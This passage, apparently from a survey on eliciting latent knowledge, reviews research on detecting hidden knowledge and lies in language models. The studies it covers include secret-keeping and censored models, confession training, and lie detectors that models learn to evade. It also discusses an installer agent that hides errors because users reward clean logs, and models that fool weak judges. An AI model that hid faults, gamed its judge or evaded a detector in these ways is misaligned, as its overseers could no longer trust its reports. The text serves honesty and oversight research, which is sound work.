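To test a method of drawing out hidden knowledge, researchers need a model that knows something it doesn't say, and they need to know the correct answer themselves. Most have trained a model to keep a particular secret or make particular mistakes. This makes the results easy to score, but a planted secret may be easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training. A few recent studies use falsehoods that the experimenters did not create. No experiment can directly test a method on the questions that ELK is meant for, because nobody knows the answers.

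### Probes trained without labels

Human labels contain human mistakes, which favour a human simulator over a direct translator. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to train a probe without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, makes two copies of a yes-or-no question, one followed by "yes" and the other by "no". The probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing each copy, and gives each copy a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

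[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues expected that little in a network besides its knowledge would fit this pattern. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly.

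A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question fits the pattern equally well. For example, a probe can give p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 whenever the question ends with the word "banana", and the reverse whenever it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, the best possible score, even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

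The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked models whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probes classified the reviews well with the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to chance with the added words, and many detected the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion. When it described Alice's general attitude but never gave her verdict, almost half of the probes still learned her verdict for the cases her attitude affected.

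In these experiments the researchers knew the correct answers and added only the distraction. Alice's case matters most for ELK, because a network that can represent what Alice thinks can presumably also represent what an evaluator thinks. Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods that work without labels will also fail to distinguish what a model knows from what someone else thinks.

### Probes trained on answers people can check

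A developer who can label easy cases correctly could train a probe on those and hope that it works on harder ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. On each of 12 sets of questions, they trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, the model trained on addition learned to accept a sum under Bob's name only if its first digit was one too high.

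The researchers then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's truthful ones, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%, or 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended.

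The result shows that a model can still represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. But Mallen and colleagues trained the model to give both answers and to switch between them based on a name. A model that has learned from its evaluators to give the same wrong answer in every context may not represent the right one as clearly.

A probe that works on short questions may also fail later in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 model that separated true answers from false ones. Telling the model it was "opposite day" and showing it a few reversed answers was enough to reverse the direction. The researchers added such cases to the probe's training data to make it more robust, then replayed longer conversations. In one,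 the AI discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it eventually described itself as a god. Answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on the correct side, but answers about the subject of the conversation switched sides.

A script from another model had a similar effect, so the model did not have to produce the conversation itself. A science-fiction story that the prompt presented as a story had a much smaller effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role that the conversation gives it. They chose dramatic conversations, so the same thing may not happen in a day of routine programming. Still, the study shows that a developer who checks a probe only on unrelated facts could miss a reversal on the subject that matters, such as what happened during the installation.

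### Models trained to keep a secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, October 2025) presents a benchmark built from three kinds of secret-keeping model.

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- One follows an instruction that arrives in an encoded form, and denies that there is one.
- One answers questions in a way that fits the user's gender, which it has learned from its training examples, and denies knowing it.

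In each trial, a weaker model acting as auditor had to guess the secret from one of the secret-keeper's responses, sometimes with the output of a technique for revealing more. The researchers knew every secret because they had planted it. They also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, which a real investigator might not know.

The most effective techniques used only text. In one, the experimenter writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. This technique and a variant in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation let the auditor identify the encoded instruction and the user's gender over 90% of the time. They worked poorly for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results.

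Techniques that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. A model asked directly for a secret can refuse without using the secret, and then there may be little trace of it to find. This limits internal methods in general, since they can detect only what the network is computing at the time.

An earlier draft of the study made the internal methods look much better because the training data for two of the secrets was so narrow that each secret left traces throughout the model's activity. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated examples. They still warn that secrets from a single round of training may be easier to find than secrets that emerge from the long, varied training of a commercial model.

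### Censored models as a natural test

Some models on the market already withhold facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (March 2026) used open-weight models that Chinese developers had trained to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often state falsehoods or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts.

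The researchers wrote 960 questions with a language model's help, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of those in the final test. To get correct answers, they collected over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model verify them. They therefore knew the answers, apart from any errors the two models shared, and had not themselves introduced Qwen3-32B's tendency to hide them.

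The strongest result came from a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Over ten attempts at each question, it revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects. The fine-tuning can't have taught it the missing facts, because the examples didn't contain them.

Two simpler techniques also worked well. One put 16 earlier questions with truthful answers into the prompt. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document that contrasted a censored AI with an unbiased one. Both also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, considerably more honest. The two Qwen3 models became less honest when they were allowed to continue the user's side of the conversation, a technique that had worked very well on planted secrets.

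No technique removed every falsehood, and some may work more by disrupting a model's habit of hiding what it knows than by encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with ordinary conversation also helped, even when the conversation had nothing to do with truthfulness, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples. If these techniques do work mainly by disrupting the habit, they could stop working on models in which it is more robust.

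The test is natural only in that the experimenters didn't create the censorship. The developers had chosen what the models should hide, and the training was shallow enough that the models sometimes told the truth anyway. An agent that hides errors because users reward clean logs would have learned to hide them without anyone intending it, and might never have had occasion to report an error truthfully.

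### General honesty training and asking about lies

Among the 2025 studies, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of cases. Anthropic, which published it, tested five settings, two of which used its commercial model Claude Sonnet 3.7 unmodified. In one of these, Claude answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were neutral but wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. In the other three settings, researchers had trained a model to conceal something, such as a coded instruction or a hidden goal.

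Wang and colleagues allowed no labels or examples from the test tasks, because a developer would have none in the cases where honesty is hardest to check. The best training method used unrelated data to teach the models to answer honestly even when a prompt encouraged deception. It raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a suitable prompt raised it to 65%, which still left about a third of the answers dishonest.

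Asking a model whether its own earlier statement was true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking the version with honesty training raised this to 0.88. Probes and other methods that work on the model's internals did worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The censored models were also good at judging their own falsehoods, as long as the researchers presented the statement as another model's. When the researchers asked directly for an admission, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

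Training a detector on lies has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. The examples included flattery, feigned inability and false explanations of how a model had reached its answer. For Google's Gemma models, fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie covered in training, but AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Much larger models did better than that without special training.

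In some tests, examples in the prompt taught a model to pick whichever answer had a star beside it. The model then justified a wrong answer with plausible arguments about the subject and never mentioned the star. One explanation Hopkins and colleagues suggest bears directly on ELK: the part of the computation that writes the justification may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case, the model could not report the reason, and training it to be honest would not help.

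They also struggled to decide which statements were lies. A lie requires the model to believe the opposite, and a second model that reviewed the labels with full information changed about a quarter of them. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found the same difficulty in models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to say it without believing it. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of such models, most of which showed only limited evidence of the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. If a detector fails on one of them, there may have been no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models and checked for the hidden belief in each.

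### Confessions in a separate report

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting its faults. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a second report listing what the instructions required, whether the answer complied, and any doubtful judgments. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty alone. The score does not affect the reward for the main answer, and the model is not penalized for admitting a violation.

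OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so if the model broke its instructions half the time, it left about 9% of its violations unconfessed. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess came from confusion, as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

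In an experiment closer to the installer case, OpenAI trained a model against a weak judge that it could fool, and used the same judge to score its confessions. The weak judge's scores for the main answers rose, while a stronger evaluator, which supplied the correct verdicts, found the answers getting worse. The confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every violation. The misbehaviour developed because the weak judge rewarded it, without anyone planting it.

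OpenAI's explanation is that an honest account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge. This is plausible for a crude trick, which the judge can recognise once the model points it out, but less so for a subtle one. Suppose the judge would discover a subtle trick on its own 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a confession of it and mark the confession as inaccurate 5% of the time. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by accurately confessing a few minor faults and leaving out the trick.

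Even perfect confessions would leave the original incentive in place. If an honest confession earns the installer the same reward whatever it did, hiding errors keeps its 1-point advantage over honest logging. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this when they compare confession to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained (quoted by the programmer Willison, 2026).

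But the developer learns about the hidden errors and can repair the task, perhaps by showing evaluators the full record. The developer can't subtract points whenever the model confesses, because the model would then gain by keeping quiet, as it does when graders score its written reasoning.

### Training with descriptions of the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues leave the feedback's faults uncorrected but tell the model about them. Each training task comes with a description of the evaluator, and the rewards match that description. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. For example, a model that installs software might train on some tasks with the description "the user sees only the log" and others with "the user also sees some of the commands", then work under the description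 "the user sees everything".

The method tries to use a model's ability to predict what an evaluator would think, the same ability that makes the human simulator a problem. If the evaluator in the description makes no mistakes, predicting their judgment requires knowing the truth.

In one of two experiments, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Correcting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. In the final test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, who was stricter than any in training.

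| Model | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine two different outcomes. In six of nine training runs the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before. Honesty also had to generalize less than the design suggests, because training already included evaluators who rewarded it. Whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, correcting the user was the better choice. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every evaluator in training had rewarded the lie.

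The other experiment comes closer to that, because all its training data were biased. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked the model for unbiased writing. Its responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after the same training without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the damage from the biased data. The model that judged the responses was closely related to the one that wrote the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

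The experimenters knew the correct sums and had chosen the slants. In both experiments, the model had no information that the evaluator lacked, so the central problem of ELK remains untested. A capable agent may also find evidence that the evaluator in the description doesn't exist.

### Using a lie detector in the reward

A developer with a working lie detector might want to use it during training, because it could greatly reduce the number of runs that need auditing. In the installer example, random audits had to cover two thirds of runs to remove the incentive to hide failures. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hidden failures and 5% of other runs, and the developer audits every flagged run. Once only one run in a hundred hides a failure, the developer would audit fewer than 6% of runs and still expose more than two thirds of hidden failures.

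The calculation assumes that the detector remains accurate while training changes the agent. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this assumption in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and one that contradicted facts in the prompt, so they knew which replies were lies. Training produced mostly honest models under some conditions, but under others it produced models that evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their replies.

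Cundy and Gleave say the approach doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because a lie that escapes the detector still gets the highest reward. They expect developers to adopt it anyway to save money. If it fails, the developer is worse off, because the detector can no longer reveal the remaining deception.

### Access, labels and proof

Probes and fine-tuning require access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside auditors usually see only inputs and outputs, as Cywiński and colleagues note. Even when the weights are open, a model can be too big for these methods, which is why Casademunt and colleagues left fine-tuning and internal methods out of their tests on the three largest models. Writing the start of a model's reply doesn't require the weights, but it does require an interface that allows it, and it works badly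 on models that always produce reasoning first.

Many of the methods also need some labels that the developer can trust. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of their examples to train the detector, so somebody has to know whether the reply is a lie in over 3,000 conversations. Wang and colleagues' honesty training doesn't need labels from the task itself but still depends on examples of honest behaviour elsewhere. Confession training can do without correct verdicts, but it relies on a judge.

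More labels would not show whether the method works where nobody can check the answers. Every success so far comes from questions with known answers, and the impossibility theorem implies that these successes can't rule out a model that is honest only when someone could catch it. A method can still be useful without that guarantee. Mallen and colleagues point out that it need not be more accurate than the evaluator or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a probe's result contradicts an agent's report, the user has a reason to check the full record of that run, provided one exists and somebody can understand it.
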